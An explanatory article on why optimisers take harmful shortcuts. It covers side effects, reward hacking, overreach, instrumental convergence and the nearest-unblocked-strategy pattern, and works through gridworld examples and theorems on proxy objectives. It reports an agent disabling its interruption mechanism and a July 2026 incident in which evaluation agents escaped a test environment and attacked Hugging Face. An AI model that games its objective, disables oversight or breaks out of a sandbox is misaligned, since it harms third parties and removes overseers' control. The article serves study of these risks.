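# Ruthless efficiency in optimisation: why the shortest route to a target can be harmful

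## What is an optimiser, and what counts as a harmful shortcut?

In the study of artificial intelligence, ruthless efficiency is the pursuit of a target by whichever route scores best, regardless of anything the target leaves out. Route-planning software that minimises only travel time will send lorries past a primary school if that saves a minute. The worry is older than computers, but it has become more practical as AI systems have moved from giving advice to taking actions, such as moving objects, running software, sending messages and spending money.

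An objective function is a rule that assigns a score to outcomes or actions. An optimiser is any process that searches among options for the one with the highest score. The options might be routes on a map, shapes for a bridge, or settings for the numerical parameters inside a neural network. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to reach a goal. A program that computes the cheapest bridge is an optimiser but hardly an agent, since it stops once it has produced a drawing.

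### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. Its designer trains it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The reward is the objective function, the training procedure is an optimiser, and the robot is the agent. If the robot compares possible routes before it moves, it is an optimiser too.

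Suppose a designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for getting the box there. A vase of water stands in the way, and the most effective route goes straight through it. Because the reward doesn't account for breakage, the robot will probably knock the vase over, even though nobody asked it to.

The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but that would protect only the vase. The robot could still damage many other things in the office, for example by shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall, and no designer can list every possible disruption in advance and set a penalty for each. Amodei and colleagues attribute the problem to how the task was specified. The designer wrote "perform task X" but wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". A human cleaner would follow those constraints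 without being told.

The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the objective does not score. Side effects need not be bad. A robot that opens a window to dry the floor also airs the room. According to the paper, there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, but side effects can be expected to be negative on average because the existing state of a place may already reflect what people prefer. Somebody put the vase there on purpose, and an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to undo such an arrangement than to improve it. This argument rests on plausibility rather than measurement, but it probably holds in most offices.

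### Side effects, specification gaming and overreach

Discussions of badly behaved AI systems often run together three kinds of failure that differ in what goes wrong.

A side effect occurs when a system completes its task but harms something else in the process. For example, if a customer asks for fast delivery, a courier might drive across a lawn and deliver the parcel on time but leave ruts in the grass.

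Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer meant it to measure. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, imagines a system whose goal is to improve schoolchildren's grades. It gives them the answers to the next test, so their grades rise but they learn nothing. This kind of failure requires a proxy, an objective that only partly captures what people want, as grades do for learning. The cleaning robot detects messes only through its sensors, so its designer may have to use a proxy too and reward it for detecting none. The robot can then earn the full reward by disabling its own vision or by covering the mess with something opaque. Where the score is a training reward, researchers call this reward hacking. DeepMind (2020) describes a real instance, in which a boat in a computer game speeds around a marina hitting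 targets and never completes the course.

Overreach is an action outside the authority the user gave, whether or not it does damage. An assistant overreaches if a tenant asks it to draft a reply to the landlord and it also sends the reply. The letter may be excellent and the landlord may agree to everything in it, but sending it was the tenant's decision. The office robot overreaches if it uses a master key it found to enter a locked room that nobody assigned to it, even if it cleans the room well.

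Overreach is not among the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out, and their robot has a task and a reward but no explicit list of permissions. The category is more needed for language-model agents, which are large language models connected to tools such as a command line, email or a browser. The password such an agent needs for its job often also gives it access to things the job doesn't require.

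A single act can belong under more than one of these headings. If the robot fetches a rug from the locked room and lays it over a coffee stain, it has gamed its score and exceeded its authority, and if the wet stain ruins the rug, it has also caused a side effect. The distinction is still useful because each failure needs a different check. To catch specification gaming, someone has to check the task itself, in this case whether the floor under the rug is clean. To catch side effects such as the broken vase, they have to check everything the task did not concern. Neither check would reveal the visit to the locked room if the robot left it spotless. Catching that requires a record of what the robot did and a clear statement of what it was allowed to do. A test that covers only finished work will therefore undercount overreach, perhaps badly.

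### Ruthless without malice

"Ruthless" here describes an objective function that gives the vase no weight and a thorough search that will therefore break the vase for the smallest gain in the score. The word should not suggest cruelty, because the robot has no pity to override, unlike a ruthless person who knows that others will suffer and acts anyway. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses "indifference" to the rest, and that an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

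Folklore blurs this point because many of its literal-minded wish-granters are also spiteful. In a comment under *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide by Katja Grace, a reader separates literal-mindedness from spite. Fictional genies look for ways to trick the person making the wish, while the other sort of agent acts only to achieve the goal and violates unstated goals along the way. People might hope to detect hostility in a machine, or to leave it out of the design, but a machine without hostility could still break the vase.

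It is also hard to blame the machine. Wolf-Brenner compares the case to a man who asks a friend for a sandwich without mentioning that he is a vegetarian, and gets ham and cheese. It would be odd to accuse the friend of violating his intentions.

Efficiency is usually what people want from a machine, even when it takes a form they did not foresee. Wolf-Brenner's example is the second game of the match between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and AlphaGo, a program trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's 37th move astonished Sedol, the spectators and the program's creators. AlphaGo estimated the probability that a human player would choose it at one in 10,000. The designers could hardly have intended that particular move, yet nobody regards it as a failure. Wolf-Brenner concludes that defining harmful shortcuts as "unintended ways of reaching the goal" is far too broad,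 since people have a machine search for an answer because they do not already know it. He suggests, without developing the idea, that the definition may confuse "unintended" with "unanticipated".

Move 37 was unanticipated but harmless, because it could affect only the position on the board, and the objective (win, within the rules) covered everything about that position that anyone cared about. The office robot's direct route is harmful, even though it is easy to anticipate, because the objective omits something people value, the robot can affect the omitted thing, and affecting it brings some advantage. If any of these conditions were missing, the same search would be harmless. A robot whose best route happens to run along the other wall will leave the vase standing, but only by luck, so a system's good record in one room is weak evidence about how it will behave in the next.

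### From Midas to a research problem

The oldest well-known version of the story is that of King Midas. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Book 11, the god Bacchus owes Midas a favour and offers him a wish. Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold, and is delighted when it works on a twig, a stone and an apple. But when his servants bring him a meal, the bread hardens in his hand, his teeth close on metal, and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. Bacchus means no harm and is sorry that Midas did not ask for something better. He grants exactly what Midas asked for, and the harm comes entirely from what the wish failed to exclude. Bacchus later tells Midas of a river that will wash the gift away.

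The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines. He doubted that people using fast machines could count on being able to undo a mistake, as Midas did by washing in a river. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) doesn't mention Midas but uses similar stories. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom, which keeps carrying water until he nearly drowns. In another, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener observed that in all such tales, magic carries out requests literally.

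His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It may make so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. His graver example is a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

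Wiener famously warned that, when we use a machine we cannot efficiently interfere with, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also explained why we may be unable to interfere, which later retellings tend to leave out. Machines work much faster than people, so human criticism of what a machine is doing may arrive long after it could have helped. A badly stated purpose is tolerable in a slow machine that someone is watching. Wiener had in mind real programs that were already beyond their makers' control to some degree, such as the checkers programs of his day, which could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

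Fiction had by then already applied the idea to robots, and Grace's guide points to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a technical name, perverse instantiation, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. It means that an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal. In his best-known case, an AI has the goal of making people smile. Programmers would picture it telling jokes. But as John Danaher notes in a commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, jokes are laborious, and paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin is much more efficient. If the programmers forbid interference with the facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. As with the penalty for breaking the vase,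 each patch closes one route and the search moves on to the next easiest.

Bostrom's smile-maker searches for the most efficient method and picks the grotesque one because it scores better. Midas's story has no such search, since the golden touch only applies a rule to whatever the king touches. The term also covers both specification gaming and side effects. A frozen grin counts as a smile without the happiness that smiles usually indicate, which is specification gaming. The side effect is paralysis, a terrible injury. The example is weak evidence about actual machines. Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of Bostrom's many imagined possibilities, because it is hard to decide what standard of plausibility to apply to claims about what an advanced AI might do.

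Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, took up the same concern two years later in more practical terms. They thought extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines were unnecessary and likely to produce imprecise speculation, so they wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking both come from a wrong objective function. Other accidents happen because the right objective is too hard to check often, or because something fails while the system is learning.

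The paper argues that bad objectives are more than individual designers' mistakes, because they have common causes and do similar kinds of damage. Knocking over furniture is bad in a very wide range of tasks, so a method that taught a robot to avoid it in one job might carry over to others. The paper also predicts that the problem will grow, since a more complex environment contains more to disturb and a more autonomous system leaves people less chance to step in. As a first experiment, it proposes a toy environment with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and many vases in the way. The obstacles would change at random in every trial while the goal stayed the same, to test whether an agent could learn to go round them without being told to.

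## Why does the best-scoring plan break things on the way?

We can see why an optimiser breaks things by considering a room with one vase and three possible routes. There are theorems about what happens to whatever an objective leaves out, but we can work out the mechanism by hand using only multiplication.

### Three routes across a room

A robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal across a room. Its designer wants it to get there quickly, so she applies a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives after four steps counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.656.

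The shortest route takes four steps and goes through a vase. A five-step route runs over a power cable, which the robot's wheels will cut. A six-step route damages nothing.

| Route | Steps | Score at discount 0.9 | Score at discount 0.99 | Score with no discounting | Score at 0.9 if breaking the vase costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 4 | 0.656 | 0.961 | 1 | 0.494 |
| Over the cable | 5 | 0.590 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.590 |
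| Clean | 6 | 0.531 | 0.941 | 1 | 0.531 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot breaks the vase because the route through it has the highest score, 0.656. The calculation doesn't include the vase, so the square it stands on counts the same as bare floor.

If we ignore the cable and treat the clean route as the only alternative, the robot avoids the vase once the penalty p for hitting it exceeds about 0.154. The robot hits the vase on step 2, so the penalty is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the robot changes its route when 0.656 − 0.81p falls below 0.531. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.020. Amodei and colleagues warned that an optimiser might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Here, the more patient robot goes through the vase to gain only about 2% of the value of its errand.

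Without discounting, all three routes score 1, so the robot has no reason either to break the vase or to spare it. It takes whichever route its software lists first, or picks at random and damages something two times in three. Even a tiny penalty for breaking the vase would be enough to save it.

It is hard to know in advance that there is a vase to protect, but once the designer knows, setting a high enough penalty for breaking it is easy. For a discount factor d, the clean route scores higher whenever the penalty exceeds d² − d⁴. This threshold never rises above 0.25, so a penalty of 1 is always enough.

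Researchers have built rooms much like this one as gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) has a grid with a vase on the shortest path to the goal, so the fastest route breaks it. In another grid, the fastest path leaves some sushi alone and only a longer path interferes with it. Whether an agent does harm by taking the shortest route therefore depends on what lies along it.

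An optimiser does protect whatever its score depends on. Another gridworld has a flask of whisky on the direct path to a goal. Drinking it earns 5 extra points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, reports that the six-step detour scores 44, while the direct path typically fails and scores about 1. A good optimiser will go round the whisky because drinking it lowers the total score, whereas breaking the vase does not.

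### Where the pressure for speed comes from

A designer may add discounting for mathematical convenience and give the agent a small preference for speed without intending to. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the suite of test environments that includes the whisky. The environments have no discounting, but the learning agents used a factor of 0.99 per step because without it their estimates of future reward could grow without limit.

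Step penalties are more deliberate. In the same suite, reaching the goal usually earns 50 points and every step loses 1, a penalty the researchers included to encourage the agent to finish sooner. Under that scoring, the three routes across the room would earn 46, 45 and 44 points, so a difference of two points determines what happens to the vase.

One of these grids has a box in the way. If the agent takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the side, where it can push it back. The researchers kept a second score, hidden from the agent, which took off 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. They trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they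 did poorly on the hidden score in environments where it differed from the visible reward.

Leike and colleagues wrote that this was to be expected because neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling such problems. The result therefore mainly demonstrates a predictable failure. They conceded that judging an agent by a score it never sees can seem unfair, but argued that such situations are likely in real applications where safety matters. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, nine years later, also hides the score from its agents. They read a description of the grid and of how moves work, but not of what makes a move dangerous. The paper also moves the same hazards into office work, such as migrating a database or handling support tickets.

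A deadline pushes the robot toward damage more strongly than a step cost does. If the robot must arrive within five steps, the clean route earns nothing. With the cable route closed, the robot can only break the vase or fail, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the penalty must exceed 0.81 before failing scores better than breaking the vase. The 0.2 penalty that the designer thought generous would therefore not protect the vase under a tight deadline.

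A limited computing budget can have the same effect without changing the objective. Suppose the robot has four possible moves at each step and its planner checks every short sequence of moves before any longer one. There are 340 sequences of up to four moves, 1,364 of up to five and 5,460 of up to six. If the planner stops after 1,364, it will have found the vase and cable routes but not the clean one. Even a perfect list of penalties would not make the robot take the clean route, because the planner never considered it.

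Finally, every extra step is another chance for something to go wrong. If the robot has a 2% chance of breaking down at each step, it completes four steps 92.2% of the time and six steps 88.6% of the time. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.98, and the penalty needed to save the vase is about 0.038. A designer can remove the discounting, the step cost and the deadline, but can't build a machine that never fails, so some pressure towards the shorter route will remain in nearly any physical task. The same is true of many digital tasks, because connections drop and programs crash.

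### The nearest unblocked strategy

After losing one vase, the designer deducts 0.2 for breaking another. She knows from the sum above that 0.154 is enough to make the vase route score below the clean route. The vase route does fall to 0.494, against 0.531 for the clean route, but the robot now cuts the power cable, because that route still scores 0.590. Her arithmetic was correct, but she had compared the vase route only with the clean one. Any vase penalty above 0.081 makes the robot choose the cable route, and no vase penalty, however large, makes it choose the clean route.

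So she penalises the cable as well, and the robot takes the clean route every day for a month. Then a colleague fits it with an arm that can open doors, so it can now take a five-step route through a side room where somebody is growing seedlings on the floor. That route scores 0.590, with no penalty for damaging the seedlings.

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. His *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a repeating cycle. The programmers dislike the attainable option that best meets the system's objective, so they add a penalty meant to exclude it, and the system's behaviour becomes acceptable. When the system can later conceive of more options, the new best one is close to the old one but just different enough to escape the penalty.

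Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. With more computing power it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a new drug that isn't on any list. When they ban it from forcibly administering any such drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then considers paying people to do it, then an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After another patch it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit it if it resists.

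The quiet period before the end is worrying because the system behaves just as a properly repaired one would. A clean record shows only that the best-scoring option the system can currently find is harmless.

Arbital lists three preconditions. The system must search for any way to reach its goal, so that if one way is blocked, it looks for another. The domain must have too many options for anyone to be sure they have described all those close to a blocked one. And the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they value. In noughts and crosses, anyone can check all nine squares, so a ban on the centre has no loophole. In chess, nobody can list all the good moves, but the rules define a win exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching the definition of good play. A system working in a real office has too many options for anyone to check, and its programmers have no exact definition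 of what they value.

People sometimes behave this way too. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often move to the nearest practice that the wording still allows. Yudkowsky admits that the comparison is loose, because people obeying laws are poor models of mathematical algorithms.

A simple instruction such as "reach the goal, but not in any bad way" would work without patches if the system already knew exactly what counts as bad. Yudkowsky argues that "bad" is one short word for an extremely complicated boundary, just as "poisonous" is one word for an intricate region in the space of possible molecules. If the system doesn't already know the whole boundary, a handful of labelled examples probably won't convey the rest. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a more hopeful view and looks for ways a system could learn from earlier patches how to write a more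 general one.

Yudkowsky concludes that the designer should permit only conservative categories of plan that she has approved, rather than everything except known harms. If she restricts the robot to a marked strip of floor, the seedlings are safe even though she has never heard of them, but the robot will also ignore any harmless shortcut outside the strip. Other researchers have tried penalising side effects in general, without naming each one.

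One reader, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, accepted nearly all of this but drew a different lesson. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises one thing subject to an ad hoc penalty, because the design seemed doomed from the start. He took the argument as a case against explicit maximisers, and thought a researcher who calls the problem unreal may only mean that future AI won't work like that. Yudkowsky bet that the alternatives, such as agents that do whatever a person would approve of, would turn out to search for a maximum internally too. Neither offered evidence on this point. Paul was right that hand-written objectives with a list of exceptions are an unpromising way to build a capable system. But training a model against the particular misbehaviour that testers caught last month looks much like adding a patch, and experiments would have to show whether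 the model learns the general lesson or only the exception.

### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky had already used a thought experiment to show how much a simple request leaves out. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind or desires. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner specifies heads and flips a coin, she will see heads. The pump only selects among futures that were already physically possible, so when several of them meet the condition, she should expect the most likely one. If the condition is too improbable, the time machine breaks down first.

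The owner can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each a different chance of being reset. If the pump resets 99% of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair and her elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so she scans a photograph of her mother and makes a reset less likely the further her mother gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her mother's body through the air. Yudkowsky also gives the pump an emergency regret button, which almost always triggers a reset when pressed. The owner reaches for it, but a burning beam falls and kills her first. The button makes a reset no more likely in a future where she can't press it than in one where she doesn't want to.

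Distance from the building is a proxy for rescue, and a patch to it, like the vase penalty, rules out only the harm it names. If the owner forbids explosions, her mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safe because a human rescuer would never think of blowing the building up, so the owner doesn't notice that she is relying on the listener to rule that out. She also cares whether her mother is burned or terrified, and whether the family dog survives. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no safe wish "smaller than an entire human morality".

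That isn't true of every wish and every pump. Suppose that, if nobody interferes, firefighters bring the mother out in one future in 100, and an explosion throws her out in one in a million. If the owner asks only that her mother be outside, a rescue is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion, and the wish will probably turn out well. Grading futures by distance can reverse those odds. If the pump resets 99.99999% of the futures in which her mother stands on the pavement, but only 99% of those in which she lands in the next street, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. The story doesn't say how steep the grading was. The danger of a wish therefore depends both on what it omits and on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the selection concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes.

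But if the nearest fire station is too far away and an ordinary rescue happens in only one future in a billion, even the modest wish produces an explosion about 1,000 times as often as a rescue. When the normal ways of getting something almost never work, most of the futures that contain it get there in a strange way.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay to correct a common misreading. The essay is about how much information a safe goal would have to contain, and he says he never meant it to show that a very intelligent machine could not understand human values.

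### Hard targets

Suppose the robot's goal lies behind a locked door. Reaching it by knocking and waiting for the owner takes 12 steps, which scores 0.282 at a discount factor of 0.9. Taking a master key from a drawer on the way takes seven steps and scores 0.478, so the robot takes the key. The key earns no reward in itself. In the room with the vase, the robot would have ignored the drawer, because a three-step detour raises the score only if it saves more than three steps later.

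Like the key, money, computing power, access to accounts and freedom from interference shorten the route to many different goals. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would therefore tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. Staying switched on is another of these intermediate goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if somebody turns it off.

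Leike and colleagues built a small version of this problem. Their agent must pass through a narrow corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes extra steps. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. If the direct walk takes 10 steps and the walk via the button takes 14, the direct walk earns 40 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30, while the detour earns 36 every time. The best-scoring plan is therefore to switch off the safety mechanism first, even though the reward includes no points for doing so.

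That plan is longer than the direct one. Efficiency here means the highest expected score, so an optimiser will take a long detour to remove an obstacle that would lower its score enough. Leike and colleagues instead wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

Making the agent more patient reduces the discounted reward it loses by sparing the vase from 0.154 to 0.020, but it can also make long, harmful preparations worthwhile. Suppose a robot can deliver one box in four steps, or spend 20 steps taking over other robots' trolleys and delivering three boxes at once. At a discount factor of 0.9, the single box is worth 0.656 and the three boxes only 0.365, so the robot leaves the trolleys alone. At 0.99, the single box is worth 0.961 and the three boxes 2.454, so it takes the trolleys.

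Instrumental convergence depends on how hard or open-ended the target is and how far ahead the agent plans. The agent must also be able to get the resource without giving up too much. None of these conditions holds for a program that sorts a list of names. For a long time, the case for instrumental convergence consisted almost entirely of arguments and toy examples.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber-security evaluation that included tasks which, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. Hundreds of its agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said in an interview that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful later, which she took as a sign of instrumental convergence. This is only one incident, and her interpretation relies partly on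 the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that drove them. Still, the theory would lead us to expect such behaviour when no ordinary plan can reach the target.

### Does the danger lie in the agent or in the plan?

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that a dangerous plan doesn't have to come from an agent. Its example is a language model that only answers questions. Unlike Cotra's agents, the model can't act, and it has no wants and no memory between answers. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a few lines of code. If the user ran this code, it would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run every program.

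That short script is an agent because it has a goal and takes actions to reach it. The model wrote it because a script that tries many ideas is a good answer to the question, and the model had become good at answering questions. It had no wish to become an agent. In the story, the user sensibly declines to run the code. If he had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. In the worst case, the programs would have started improving one another and spread through the computers they could reach.

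Forbidding the particular route doesn't help much. When the user tells the model not to call on itself, it suggests using a different model. When he asks only for advice on building a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating machines that somebody could turn into a weapon. On this view, the danger comes from being so good at general tasks that dangerous things become possible, and an agent only carries them out. The essay contrasts this with Yudkowsky's position, which it interprets as saying that the danger lies in searching over possible futures. In the essay's example, search happens during the training that built the model and again when the script tries out one idea after another, but not when the model answers.

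The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the best answers to a broad question are dangerous ones, which is plausible for "as many paperclips as possible" but false for "200 paperclips by Friday", where buying them from a shop is hard to improve on. The second is that the model can find such answers, although, as the essay admits, nothing in training rewarded answers so far beyond the examples it learned from. The third is that somebody or something will carry out the plan. When the essay appeared, that meant a person pasting the code into a computer. Language-model agents now routinely run the code they write, so this assumption has gained more plausibility than the other two.

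The weakest assumption in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* seems to be that its model would treat the answer yielding the most paperclips as the best one, even though the essay describes the model as tuned for plausibility, informativeness and honesty. A model trained to give answers that people approve of might rank an uncontrolled script below an online order, even if the script would bring in far more paperclips. The essay's only reason to think otherwise is the general idea that optimising widely and hard enough breaks things. A critical commenter similarly complains that the essay starts from a high-level intuition, builds elaborate explanations around it and then presents it as an argument.

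That criticism is fair, but part of the essay's argument still holds. The script is as dangerous as whatever it would do when run, even if the model that wrote it had no bad motives. Likewise, the route through the vase would still have broken it if the robot had only printed the plan and a person had walked it blindfolded.

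## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

A vase breaks only if it stands on the best route, but Stuart Russell made a more general claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to an online discussion about AI. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

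Variables left out of an objective tend to go to extremes when they compete with the target for the same resources. Suppose a farm manager's bonus depends only on how much wheat she grows. Every strip of hedge she removes makes room for more wheat, so she has no reason to stop until none is left. The colour of the barn doesn't affect her bonus either, but it takes no land from the wheat, so she leaves it alone. Omitted variables therefore go to extremes often, as Russell claims, but not always.

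### A recommender with four aims

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes. A person's true utility, which measures everything she wants, rises with each attribute. A resource constraint limits how much of everything she can have at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. She can't write down everything she wants, so she gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as it can go.

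Their example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. User attention and page space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality alone.

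Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with low revenue and quality but high diversity and well-being. The system scores only revenue and quality, so it raises those two together and lets diversity and well-being fall together.

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

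Optimising the proxy works very well at first. True utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value the constraint allows, even though the system is already cutting diversity and well-being. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers true utility. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 1% but lowers true utility by almost 2 points, leaving the designers worse off than when they started.

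Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point using sensitivity, their term for how much true utility changes per unit of resource spent on an attribute. In this example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and moving resources between attributes can't raise true utility any further. The proxy contains no information about that point, so the system continues past it.

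### Why omitted attributes fall to the floor

Theorem 1 in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* applies to any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes and omits at least one other. The theorem shows that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The robot can't have maximised the proxy if an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the shared resource without changing the proxy, and the robot could then raise the proxy by using that resource on an attribute it covers. At (7, 7, 1, 1), for example, cutting diversity from 1 to 0.9 is a terrible trade for the designers, but it raises the proxy because it frees 0.19 units of the constraint, enough to increase revenue from 7 to about 7.014.

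Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the theorem is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad, since an attribute at its minimum does little harm if people would have given it up anyway. They therefore needed another theorem to establish when the damage outweighs the gains.

Theorem 2 requires a condition called compactness. For any chosen level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good must include its edge and not extend to infinity. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The condition tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns or takes steadily more resources to increase. If it holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any chosen level, however low, provided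 that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, so no weaker condition would give the same guarantee.

The recommender example can't show outcomes this bad. The constraint squares diversity, and the square of a negative number is positive, so letting diversity fall below zero would use up room under the constraint instead of freeing it. Zero is therefore the floor for diversity in that example, and true utility can't go below zero either.

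*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of the same model, gives a smaller example that shows the role of the floor more clearly. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy covers only happiness. With a floor of 0, the optimiser ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If beauty can fall to −5, happiness rises by only 0.07 and true utility drops from 4.25 to −0.68. With a floor of −100, true utility ends near −96. Almost all the extra harm comes from how far beauty can fall, and the optimiser gains very little happiness from it.

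### Does optimising a proxy always make things worse?

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

It is too weak because the guarantee depends on low floors, and the real floors may not be low. In the example with happiness and beauty, suppose the world starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4. Maximising happiness alone helps, raising true utility to 4.25, although a complete objective would have raised it to 6.64. If the world starts at (3, 3) instead, the same final state lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25. The harm from a bad objective therefore depends partly on how good the starting state was.

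Compactness is too strong an assumption because it rules out any true utility that has a lowest possible value. Surely proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth maps the utility in the happiness-and-beauty example into the range between 0 and 1, keeping the ranking of states the same. Compactness then fails, but the optimiser still sacrifices all the beauty.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that, in every state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy never reaches the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that any possible world in which that attribute hits the floor is worse than today's. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.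 Neth's example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers currently have some significance, and no quantity of papers could make up for losing all of it, the department will eventually regret its target.

Actual Balance is a more believable condition than compactness, but harm can occur without it. The recommender that started at (1, 1, 7, 7) doesn't satisfy it, because a site with no diversity could still reach a true utility of 17.3, above the starting value of 16, by dividing its resources equally among the other three attributes. The same is true of a site with no well-being. True utility still falls to 14.1 because the optimiser removes both at once. Checking omitted attributes one at a time can therefore make a proxy look safer than it is.

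Neth also stresses that these results are about the long run. They show where the optimiser ends up, but not how soon it gets there or whether true utility rises first. The model also leaves out uncertainty and other agents. Even so, Neth thinks it creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to make real decisions by maximising a number, because a number that reflected everything we value would be too complicated to write down, and maximising one that we can write down will eventually lead to bad decisions.

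### Objectives that leave nothing out

Designers may need more than a complete list of attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that omit something, and Neth points out two other kinds. A proxy can include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding them up when some matter much more than others. It can also measure something people don't care about, chosen because it usually goes along with something they do.

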